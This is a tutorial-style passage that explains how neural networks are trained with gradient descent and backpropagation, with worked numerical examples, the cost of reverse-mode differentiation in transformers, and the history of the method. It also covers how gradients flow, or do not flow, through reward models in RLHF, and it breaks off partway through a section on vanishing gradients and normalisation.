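# Gradient Descent and Backpropagation: How Neural Networks Are Trained, and How Gradients Work in RLHF Reward Models

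## What a gradient is and what training does with it

Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training neural networks, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A network contains many adjustable numbers. A training program measures how badly the network does on some data, calculates how a small change in each number would affect that measure, and then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves it. After many thousands of these shifts, a network that began with random numbers can recognise images or continue a text. Backpropagation is the algorithm that makes it practical to calculate the effect of changing each number in networks with billions of them.

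Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) extends gradient-based training to tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. People compare a language model's answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. Engineers then use the reward model's scores to train the language model. Both networks are trained with gradients, but the gradient passes through the reward model only during the reward model's own training. In the standard method, the language model's training uses only the reward model's score, so no gradient passes through the reward model at that stage.

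### Networks, parameters and loss

A neural network is a function. It takes an input x, a list of numbers that encodes a picture or a text, and returns an output f(x; θ), where θ (theta) stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The function is a chain of layers. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) uses a common type of layer as its main example. Such a layer multiplies its input list by a table of weights W, adds a list of further parameters b, applies a simple nonlinear function s to each entry, and returns s(Wx + b). Often s is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without s, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. A speech-recognition network of the mid-2010s had five to seven such layers and tens of millions of parameters. GPT-3,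 the language model that OpenAI built in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does. Given n examples, each an input x_i with a correct output y_i, it is usually an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x_1; θ), y_1) + … + ℓ(f(x_n; θ), y_n)]

Here ℓ compares one output with one correct answer, for instance by squaring the difference. For a yes-or-no task, gradient descent doesn't work if ℓ is simply 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the parameters almost never flips an answer, so the count of mistakes stays flat and then jumps, giving no indication of which way to adjust the parameters. Bottou and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a smooth substitute such as log(1 + exp(−hy)), where y is +1 or −1 and h is the network's output. This falls steadily as h moves towards the correct sign, so even improvements too small to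 change an answer reduce it.

Engineers want a low loss on data that was not used in training, and they check for it with examples they have held back. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this. A function that stored the right answer to every training example and returned arbitrary answers for all other inputs would make no mistakes on the training data but might be useless on anything new.

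### The gradient, and one step of descent

The derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes, with everything else held fixed. If the derivative is −6, raising the parameter by a very small amount lowers the loss by about six times that amount. The gradient, usually written ∇L(θ), is the list of these derivatives, one for each parameter.

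Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a loss with two parameters, which can be written L(u, v) = 0.1u² + 2v². Its gradient is (0.2u, 4v). At u = −5, v = −2, the gradient is (−1, −8), so the loss there is eight times as sensitive to v as to u. For a small step, the change in loss is approximately −1 times the step in u plus −8 times the step in v. Among small steps of the same length, the one directly opposite the gradient makes this sum lowest, and the same argument holds for any number of parameters. This is why the gradient is usually described as the direction of steepest increase, and its negative as the direction of steepest descent.

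However, the negative gradient is the direction of steepest descent only at the current point, and it may not point toward the minimum. The minimum of this loss is at (0, 0), so reaching it from (−5, −2) requires moving mostly along u, but the negative gradient there, (1, 8), points almost entirely along v.

Gradient descent turns the gradient into a rule for changing the parameters:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

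The factor η (eta) is the learning rate, a positive number that the engineer chooses and that sets the size of each step. The simplest worked case has one parameter w and the loss L(w) = (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. The derivative is 2(w − 3). Start at w = 0 with η = 0.1. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6, the update is w ← 0 − 0.1 × (−6), and w becomes 0.6. The loss falls from 9 to 5.76. Repeating the rule gives:

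| Step | w before | Loss before | Gradient | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | −6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5.76 | −4.8 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 3.69 | −3.84 | 1.464 |
| 4 | 1.464 | 2.36 | −3.07 | 1.771 |

The steps shrink although η stays the same, because the gradient shrinks as w approaches 3. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after twenty steps w is about 2.97. The derivative gives a good estimate of the change in loss only for short moves. In the first row, multiplying the slope of −6 by the move of 0.6 gives a predicted drop of 3.6, but the loss falls by only 3.24 because the curve flattens along the way. If the learning rate is too large, the updates overshoot the minimum by more each time.

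### Minibatches

The loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. Computing it exactly requires running the network on the whole dataset for every step. In practice, engineers draw a small random sample, called a minibatch, and use its average gradient for each step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

A dataset of two examples can show the effect of sampling. Suppose one example has the loss (w − 2)² and the other (w − 4)². Their average is (w − 3)² + 1, which has the same gradient as the loss in the table. At w = 0 the two examples have gradients −4 and −8. A random draw gives one of these instead of the true gradient of −6, but the average over draws is exactly −6, so the estimate is called unbiased. At w = 3 the true gradient is zero, but the two examples give +2 and −2. With a constant learning rate, a run that samples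 one example at a time therefore keeps jittering around the minimum instead of settling there.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the variance of a minibatch's gradient estimate as the variance for one example divided by b, when the b examples are drawn independently. A minibatch four times as large therefore halves the typical error. Data loaders instead shuffle the dataset and draw examples without repeats, which multiplies the variance by (n − b)/(n − 1), where n is the number of examples in the dataset. This factor is close to 1 for a small sample from a large dataset and zero when the sample is the whole dataset.

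Enlarging the sample therefore improves accuracy by less and less, while the computation grows in proportion to the sample's size. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. The exact gradient takes ten times as much computation as it would on the smaller set and is no different, whereas a random sample of a given size takes the same computation in either case. Real datasets rarely contain exact copies on this scale, but many of their examples are similar. Training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 1.28 million images takes 450,000 updates with minibatches of 256. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that the same number of updates with exact gradients would take 5,000 times as much computation.

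Hardware makes larger samples worthwhile, even though that arithmetic alone favours using a single example per update. Graphics processors handle many examples at once, and every update carries a fixed overhead. In the textbook's small test on 1,500 wind-tunnel measurements, raising the minibatch size from 1 to 100, and the learning rate in proportion, cut the time for one pass through the data from 1.8 seconds to 0.023. The loss was almost the same (0.249 against 0.245).

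### Gradient, backpropagation and gradient descent

The gradient is a quantity determined by the network, its parameters and the data, however it is computed. People often say "backpropagation" when they mean the whole of training, which obscures the difference between the gradient and the procedures that compute and use it. That difference matters for RLHF.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. Another way is to change a parameter slightly and measure how the loss changes. In the example above, raising w from 0 to 0.001 lowers the loss from 9 to 8.994001, and dividing the change in loss by the change in w gives −5.999, very near the true −6. This works well for a single parameter, but with 175 billion parameters it would take 175 billion extra runs of the network per step.

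Gradient descent is one way to use the gradient. Most large networks are trained with rules that rescale or average the gradient before each step, and an engineer who wants to raise a number rather than lower it adds the gradient instead of subtracting it. One can also run backpropagation without changing the parameters, for example to find out which parts of an input most affect the output. Whether a gradient passes through the reward model is therefore a question about which derivatives the backward computation includes, and the training may well use gradient steps even if none passes through it.

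### Language models and the stages of RLHF

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that they are all positive and add up to 1. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. In pretraining, the long first phase on text from the internet, the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to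 the token that came next. The loss is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

A model with a low loss of this kind continues text well, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model straight from pretraining, began with George W. Bush but went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a list of calendar facts. In the book's online text, the RLHF Book, a model with RLHF-style training, Tülu 3 405B, replies to the same words with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his presidency.

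*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic recipe for getting from one to the other. It is the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts, to produce a supervised model. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons, with a loss that falls as its scores agree better with the human choices. The last stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. A copy of the supervised model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the copy's parameters to make high-scoring responses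 more likely. The contractors preferred the largest resulting model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3 has.

The copy that changes in the last stage is the policy. In reinforcement learning generally, as Lambert explains, a policy is a function that assigns to each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire response, so the policy is simply the language model, seen as a distribution over responses. Three other networks take part in its training:

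| Network | Where its parameters come from | Role in the last stage | Do its parameters change then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Copy of the supervised model | Generates the responses | Yes |
| Reward model | Supervised model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number | Scores each finished response | No |
| Reference model | The supervised model itself | Anchors the policy, which pays a charge (the KL penalty) for moving away from it | No |
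| Value network | Copy of the reward model | Estimates what score to expect, which makes the policy's gradient less noisy | Yes |

The networks can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a full-size reward model could be unstable. Some later methods use fewer than four networks, for instance by omitting the value network.

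Lambert now counts RLHF as just one component of post-training, alongside supervised training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a check of the answer, for example to a math problem. Preference-trained reward models are still used where no such check exists. DeepSeek's R1, famous for learning to reason from verifiable rewards, still went through a final stage that combined those rewards with scores from preference-trained reward models. Training recipes have also grown longer. By 2026, several laboratories were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew on nine specialists.

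## How backpropagation computes every derivative in one backward pass

Each of these training stages needs a gradient, and backpropagation computes it in two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the network on its input and calculates the loss. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back towards the input, layer by layer, using values saved from the forward pass. The method takes little computation because of the order in which it multiplies the terms of the chain rule.

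### The chain rule

Suppose that x determines y, and y determines L. Then

dL/dx = dL/dy × dy/dx

If y rises three times as fast as x, and L rises twice as fast as y, then L rises 3 × 2 = 6 times as fast as x. A longer chain works the same way, with one rate to multiply for each step.

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and returns another, so its derivatives form a table, called the Jacobian. The table has one row for each output and one column for each input, and each entry is the derivative of its row's output with respect to its column's input. When one function's output is the input to another, the Jacobian of the combination is the product of the two Jacobians, with the later function's on the left.

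For example, let p = uv and q = u + v. At u = 2, v = 3, the Jacobian has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 1). Let L = p² + q. Since p = 6, the derivatives of L with respect to p and q form the row (12, 1). Multiplying this row by the Jacobian gives (12 × 3 + 1 × 1, 12 × 2 + 1 × 1), or (37, 25), which are the derivatives of L with respect to u and v. Each is a sum of two terms because u and v each affect L through both p and q.

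### From each layer to the one before

In a stack of layers of the type s(Wx + b), layer k performs two steps:

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

hₖ = s(zₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, and h₀ is the network's input. The error signal δₖ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of zₖ.

The backward pass begins with the error signal at the output. If the last layer has no nonlinear function and the loss is half the squared error, that signal is the output minus the target. For a language model with a softmax output and the pretraining loss, the signal for each token in the vocabulary is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it is the correct token. For example, a probability of 0.8 for the correct token gives a signal of −0.2.

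Now suppose the program has δₖ₊₁ and needs δₖ. The j-th entry of hₖ influences the loss only through the next layer, where it enters the i-th sum with the weight Wᵢⱼ. Raising the entry by a tiny amount changes that sum by Wᵢⱼ times the amount, and this changes the loss by δᵢWᵢⱼ times the amount, where δᵢ is the i-th entry of δₖ₊₁. Adding these effects over all i gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the j-th entry. Doing this for every j amounts to multiplying δₖ₊₁ by the transpose Wₖ₊₁ᵀ, which is the weight table with its rows and columns swapped. That gives the derivatives with respect to hₖ, and multiplying by the slope s′ of the nonlinear function converts them into derivatives with respect to zₖ:

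δₖ = (Wₖ₊₁ᵀδₖ₊₁) ⊙ s′(zₖ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If s(z) is max(0, z), its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The slope is undefined at z = 0, and programs usually use 0 there.

The parameters' derivatives follow directly. A weight in layer k multiplies one entry of hₖ₋₁ and adds the result to one entry of zₖ, so its derivative is the error signal at that entry of zₖ times the input that the weight multiplied. For the whole layer:

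∂L/∂Wₖ = δₖhₖ₋₁ᵀ

∂L/∂bₖ = δₖ

A weight whose input was zero gets a derivative of zero, because changing the weight would not have changed the loss. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives the same equations for its networks, apart from notation. Each step back multiplies the signal by more weights and slopes, so in a deep network the signal can shrink to almost zero.

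### A complete backward pass

The smallest network with a hidden layer has two weights. Let the input be x = 2, the first weight w₁ = 0.5 and the second w₂ = 2. The hidden value is h = sigmoid(w₁x), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is w₂h, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

The forward pass gives z = 0.5 × 2 = 1, then h = sigmoid(1) = 0.7311, then an output of 2 × 0.7311 = 1.4621. The output is too high by 0.4621, so the loss is ½ × 0.4621² = 0.1068.

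The backward pass needs the slope of the sigmoid, which is h(1 − h) = 0.7311 × 0.2689 = 0.1966. It then takes five multiplications or subtractions:

| Derivative of the loss with respect to | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| output | 1.4621 − 1 | 0.4621 |
| w₂ | 0.4621 × h = 0.4621 × 0.7311 | 0.338 |
| h | 0.4621 × w₂ = 0.4621 × 2 | 0.9242 |
| z | 0.9242 × 0.1966 | 0.1817 |
| w₁ | 0.1817 × x = 0.1817 × 2 | 0.363 |

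Both derivatives are positive, so lowering either weight lowers the loss. The derivative for w₁ reuses the 0.4621 from the first row, and in a deeper network every earlier layer would reuse the signal from the layer after it. One more multiplication (0.1817 × w₁) gives the derivative with respect to the input x, 0.091. Training doesn't use this derivative when x is fixed data, but the same calculation is needed whenever x is the output of another network.

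Changing a weight slightly and recomputing the loss is a good way to check the derivative. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the loss from 0.106776 to 0.107140. Dividing the increase in loss by 0.001 gives 0.364, compared with 0.3634 from the backward pass. The small difference comes from the curvature of the loss, and it nearly disappears if one computes the loss at w₁ = 0.501 and w₁ = 0.499 and divides the difference by 0.002. Werbos (1990), in *Backpropagation Through Time*, recommends this kind of test for finding bugs in gradient code.

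One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 would move w₁ to 0.464 and w₂ to 1.966, lowering the loss from 0.1068 to 0.0836.

### Values that are used more than once

In that network, each weight affects the loss through a single route. In most networks, a value affects the loss through many routes, and its derivative is the sum of the contributions from all of them. Werbos illustrates this with two equations, z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 adds 3 to z₃ directly. It also raises z₂ by 4, which adds another 5 × 4 = 20 to z₃, so the total derivative of z₃ with respect to z₁ is 23.

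The backward pass adds up the contributions to the derivative at each unit before moving to the previous layer, so it uses each connection only once. One could calculate the same derivatives by multiplying along every route from a parameter to the loss and adding up the products, but as Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, the effort of going route by route typically grows exponentially with depth. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, there are 100¹⁰ routes from a single input to the output, but only 90,000 connections between the hidden layers.

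A network can also use the same parameter more than once. A language model applies the same weight tables to every token in a sequence, so the derivative for a weight is a sum over positions. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts one contribution for each token of each sequence in the batch, so a batch of four sequences of 2,000 tokens would give 8,000 contributions to add up for each weight. For networks that run the same layer repeatedly, Rumelhart and colleagues treated each repetition as a separate layer, calculated a derivative for each copy of a weight, and then changed all the copies by the same amount, in proportion to the average derivative.

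### Automatic differentiation

Engineers now rarely write the backward pass by hand. They write the forward calculation as an ordinary program, and as it runs, a library such as PyTorch records each elementary operation, like an addition, a multiplication or an exponential. The library then goes through the record in reverse order, applying the derivative rule for each operation. This is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and backpropagation is the special case in which the program is a neural network followed by a loss.

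Automatic differentiation computes a derivative's numerical value, while the symbolic differentiation that students learn produces a formula, which can be much longer than the original. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Starting from x and applying the rule "replace l with 4l(1 − l)" three times gives a fairly compact expression, but before simplification its derivative is a sum of four long products that repeat many of the same pieces. Automatic differentiation avoids this repetition by calculating each piece once, storing its value and reusing it.

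Backpropagation also works for programs with loops and branches, because the library records only the operations that the program carried out on that run. However, the choice of branch contributes nothing to the derivative. If a program returns 2x when x is above 1 and 5x otherwise, the library computes a slope of 2 or 5, which does not reflect the jump at x = 1. Ordinary backpropagation also cannot pass a derivative through the random draw of a token.

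### Why the backward direction is cheaper

The chain rule gives the same answer from either end of the product, but the amount of work can be very different. Consider ten layers, each with a 1,000-by-1,000 Jacobian matrix, followed by a loss. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the last layer's output form a single row of 1,000 numbers. Starting from the loss, the program multiplies a row by a matrix ten times, at a million multiplications each, or 10 million in total. Starting from the input, it has to multiply matrices by matrices, at a billion multiplications each, or about 9 billion in total. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the general rule for a chain with many inputs and a fixed number of outputs: the work grows with the square of the width when starting from the output, and with its cube when starting from the input.

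In practice, the backward pass multiplies a row by each Jacobian without computing the Jacobian itself, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes. This saves a lot of work for a function like max(0, z), which acts on each entry separately. For a list of 12,288 numbers, the width of GPT-3's layers, the Jacobian would have 151 million entries, and all those off the diagonal would be zero. The program instead multiplies each entry of the error signal by the corresponding slope.

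Forward-mode automatic differentiation starts from the inputs and carries a derivative alongside each value as the program runs. To get the derivative for w₁ in the small network, forward mode starts with a rate of change of 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Then z changes at a rate of 2, h at 0.1966 × 2 = 0.3932, the output at 0.7864, and the loss at 0.4621 × 0.7864 = 0.363. This matches the backward pass, but w₂ needs another run. One run of forward mode gives the derivatives of every output with respect to one input, whereas one run of reverse mode gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input.

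For a network with P parameters and one loss, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Work for the whole gradient | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences (nudge each parameter) | P + 1 ordinary runs, or 2P if nudging both ways | Approximate | Little more than an ordinary run |
| Forward mode | P runs, each about twice the cost of an ordinary one | Exact up to rounding | About twice an ordinary run |
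| Reverse mode | One forward and one backward pass | Exact up to rounding | Grows with the number of operations |

The estimate of how much computation a single forward-mode run takes comes from *Second-Order Forward-Mode Automatic Differentiation for Optimization* (2024). Baydin and colleagues report that reverse mode always takes less than 6 times as much computation as the function itself, and typically 2 to 3 times as much. They also timed the three methods on a formula from thermodynamics. With 50 variables, finite differences took 28.6 times as long as the formula itself, forward mode 7.7 times and reverse mode 2.0 times. The first two ratios are lower than a simple count of runs would suggest, but both kept rising with the number of variables, while reverse mode took about twice as long as the formula from 8 variables to 50.

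Finite differences can also be inaccurate. If the nudge is large, the curvature of the loss distorts the estimate. If it is very small, the two losses are so close together that rounding errors obscure the difference. Baydin and colleagues consider this a lesser obstacle than the number of runs, because neural networks tolerate some error in their gradients.

The advantage of reverse mode depends on the function having only one output, or a few. A loss and a reward model's score both meet this condition because each is a single number. Griewank calls the small amount of computation needed for gradients the "cheap gradient principle" and says that no such principle holds for Jacobians. His example is a function that calculates one number from n inputs and multiplies it by m different constants. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, evaluating the function takes about 2,000 multiplications,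 but its Jacobian has a million entries, generally all different, and any method has to compute each of them.

### The cost in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer combines large tables of weights with attention, which lets the calculation at one token use information from other tokens. The usual estimate is that a transformer's backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as its forward pass.

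The factor of two comes from the weight tables, which account for most of the computation. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation data, counts the operations for a table with n weights. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2n operations. The backward pass multiplies the error signal by the weights to get the signal for the layer before, and by the layer's input to get the weights' own derivatives. Each of these products takes 2n operations, so the backward pass takes 4n and the total is 6n. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on one token takes about a trillion operations.

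This estimate leaves out attention between tokens. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the forward pass of a standard transformer layer as 24BTd² + 4BT²d arithmetic operations, for B sequences of T tokens and a layer width of d. The second term is for attention and equals T/(6d) times the first. With GPT-3's width and 2,048 tokens, attention adds less than 3%. With 100,000 tokens at the same width, attention would take more arithmetic than the rest of the layer, so the 6n rule would be far too low. The backward pass would still take about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

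Running time is not exactly proportional to the amount of arithmetic. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model at 7.7 milliseconds forward and 11.9 backward, a ratio of about 1.5. They attribute this to their software sending data between processors while it calculated weight derivatives, which reduced the time the backward pass spent waiting.

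### Stored activations and recomputation

The layer equations show why reverse mode needs so much memory. The derivative of a weight depends on the layer's input hₖ₋₁, and the error signal depends on the slope at zₖ. The forward pass computes these numbers, called activations, from the first layer to the last, but the backward pass uses them from the last to the first. The program therefore has to keep the first layer's activations until the end of the backward pass.

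Korthikanti and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this store. Without any memory-saving techniques, a transformer layer stores sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes, where s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences, h the layer width and a the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. For GPT-3, with 96 heads, 96 layers and a sequence of 2,048 tokens, this is 2.9 gigabytes per layer and 275 gigabytes in total. The graphics processors in their experiments had 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the parameters take up memory too.

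The usual remedy, called gradient checkpointing, is to discard most activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. The program keeps the activations only at certain layers, the checkpoints. When the backward pass reaches a stretch between two checkpoints, the program runs that stretch forward again from the earlier one. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) works out the best spacing for a simple stack of n layers. With k equal stretches, the program has to hold k checkpoints and the activations of one stretch of n/k layers. The total is smallest when k is about √n. For 100 layers, that means storing about 20 layers' worth of activations instead of 100. Checkpointing doesn't change the gradient, and *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) describes the outcome as mathematically and numerically equivalent with or without it.

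If the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units to four, or by 33%. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 39% increase in running time on the 22-billion-parameter model. They found that most of this was avoidable, because the activations that attention computes for every pair of tokens, which account for the 5as/h in the formula, take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to reproduce. They estimated that recomputing only these would save 70% of GPT-3's activation memory with 2.7% more arithmetic. In the timing test, this selective method increased running time by 7% instead of 39%.

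A network that only generates or scores text can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. This is one reason the reward model and the reference model take less memory than a policy of the same size in the last stage of RLHF.

### Stopping the gradient

Engineers sometimes want to use a value without sending a gradient back through it. A stop-gradient operation, called "detach" in PyTorch, returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and sends back zero in the backward pass, so the value acts as a constant. Applying it to h in the small network above leaves the loss at 0.1068 and the derivative for w₂ at 0.338, but makes the derivative for w₁ zero.

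With a stop-gradient, backpropagation may no longer return the true gradient of the loss. For example, w × stop(w) has the same value as w², so its true derivative at w = 3 is 6. Backpropagation returns 3 because it treats stop(w) as a constant. A training program that uses stop-gradients can therefore move parameters in a direction other than steepest descent on the reported loss, often by design.

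One current use is to save computation. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same group of layers several times in a loop, and treats the state that enters the last few loops as a constant. The earlier loops then need only a forward pass, which takes 2 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. With four loops and a gradient through the last two, the looped layers take 16 operations per parameter and token instead of 24. The resulting gradient omits the contribution from the first two loops.

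Stopping the gradient is different from freezing parameters. A frozen layer keeps its weights fixed, but the error signal can still pass through it to earlier layers. In the small network, freezing w₂ does not change the derivative for w₁, which still includes the factor w₂ = 2. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* gives an example in which the final layer of a language model is frozen. The backward pass through that layer skips the weight derivatives, so it takes only as much computation as the forward pass, but it still passes the error signal to the layers below.

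In RLHF, therefore, fixing the reward model's parameters would not by itself prevent a gradient from passing through the model to the policy. In the standard method, the gradient cannot reach the policy because the reward model receives responses randomly sampled from the policy.

### Who discovered backpropagation

Several people discovered the method independently while working on different problems. Seppo Linnainmaa described reverse mode in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa had the idea on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He wanted to know how rounding errors in a long calculation affect its final result. The effect of an error at one step is roughly the error times the derivative of the result with respect to that step, so he needed the derivatives that a backward pass computes. The thesis was in Finnish and did not concern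 neural networks. He published part of it in English in 1976 but did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little attention until the late 1980s.

Others had used similar ideas earlier. Baydin and colleagues trace the core idea of reverse mode to the control theory of the 1950s and 1960s, in which researchers calculated backwards in time to work out how to steer a system. Griewank mentions a chemical engineer who used the method about five years before Linnainmaa. In 1980, Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program that automatically produced the reverse mode of a calculation written in a general-purpose programming language.

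Paul Werbos applied the method to models that learn from data. When he presented the idea to the Harvard faculty in 1972, they doubted that such complicated calculations were valid. In response, he proved a version of the chain rule that separates a variable's direct effect from its total effect, like the 3 and the 23 in his example. His dissertation followed in 1974, and that year he used the method to fit a model for predicting nationalism and social communications. He had trouble getting the work published, and his paper applying it to neural networks didn't come out until 1982.

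David Rumelhart rediscovered the method that same year without knowing of Werbos's work. *backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws on interviews with the researchers, recounts that Geoffrey Hinton at first told him it would not work. One of Hinton's objections was that two hidden units that start with the same weights receive the same derivatives and so remain identical. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams breaks this symmetry by starting with small random weights.

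That paper made backpropagation famous, largely by showing what hidden layers could learn. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the family trees of 12 English and 12 Italian people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", the network had to name the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about what any two people had in common. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the other four right. Among the six hidden units that encoded the first person, one represented nationality, another the generation and another the branch of the family. The network learned these features, which nobody had specified, because they helped reduce the loss.

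The paper credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with discovering variants independently, but it does not mention Linnainmaa or Werbos. The dispute over credit resumed when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected to the citation for Hinton's 2019 Honda Prize. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation."

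## When gradients vanish, explode or carry no information

Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly, apart from rounding, but the gradient can still be useless for training. It can be so small that the parameters hardly move, or so large that a single step ruins the network. It can also be an ordinary size but almost the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Vanishing and exploding gradients come mainly from depth, and engineers now have good remedies for them. Uninformative gradients come from the task, and a larger or deeper network does not help.

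### How depth shrinks or inflates the signal

At every layer, the backward pass multiplies the error signal by a weight matrix and by the slopes of the nonlinear function. In a chain of layers with one sigmoid unit each, that slope is h(1 − h), where h is the unit's output, and it never exceeds 0.25. If every weight is 1, the signal twenty layers back is at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹², times the original. With a learning rate that suits the last layer, the first layer would barely change. Weights of 4 would compensate for slopes of 0.25, but only while every unit stays near h = 0.5. At h = 0.95 the slope is 0.0475, so the signal shrinks even with a weight of 4.

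Even factors close to 1 have large effects over enough layers. A signal that shrinks by a tenth at each of 100 layers ends up at 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size. If it grows by a tenth at each layer instead, it ends up almost 14,000 times as large (1.1¹⁰⁰). A step based on a gradient that large moves the parameters far beyond the region where the derivatives predict how the loss will change, so engineers often cap the gradient's length (gradient clipping).

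Researchers first studied the problem in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer once for each element of a sequence. A sequence of 100 elements makes the network 100 layers deep, and because those layers share the same weights, large and small factors in the gradient are less likely to cancel out. Sepp Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient in his 1991 diploma thesis. In 1994, Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi described a trade-off behind it. To store information reliably, a recurrent network has to damp small disturbances, but this also shrinks the gradient with respect to early inputs. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to address the problem. It is a recurrent network whose memory cells carry their contents forward by addition.

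### Remedies and the Jacobian product

For a layer of the form s(Wx + b), the Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of s. Backpropagation through many layers multiplies many of these Jacobians together, and each remedy changes them in a different way.

The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, makes every entry on the diagonal of D either 1 or 0. Along a path of active units, the slopes multiply to 1 at any depth, so only the weights can shrink or enlarge the gradient. But a unit whose z is negative for every training example has a slope of 0 on all of them, so its weights receive no gradient. It stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers make its z positive for some example. Smoother functions reduce this risk. For example, SiLU, which is z × sigmoid(z), has a slope of 0.07 at z = −1.

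Functions made of flat steps are an extreme case because their slope is zero almost everywhere. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) examines a function that rounds its input down to one of 56 levels. When steep sigmoids replaced the steps, training was slow and sometimes failed completely. The gradient caused the difficulty, since an update rule that does not use it solved the same problem efficiently.

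Initialisation sets the starting size of the weights in W. Each entry of the error signal is a sum over the m units in the next layer. If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance v, this sum multiplies the signal's mean square by mv. ReLU then sets about half of the entries to zero, so the overall factor is about mv/2. Kaiming He's group derived the choice v = 2/m in 2015, which makes this factor 1. For layers of 1,000 units, that means a standard deviation of 0.0447. With 0.05 instead, the signal would grow about 70,000-fold over 100 layers, and with 0.04 it would shrink about 70,000-fold. Initialisation only controls the signal's size at the start of training, because the weights change afterwards.

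Normalisation layers keep the scale under control throughout training. RMSNorm divides a list of numbers by its root mean square:

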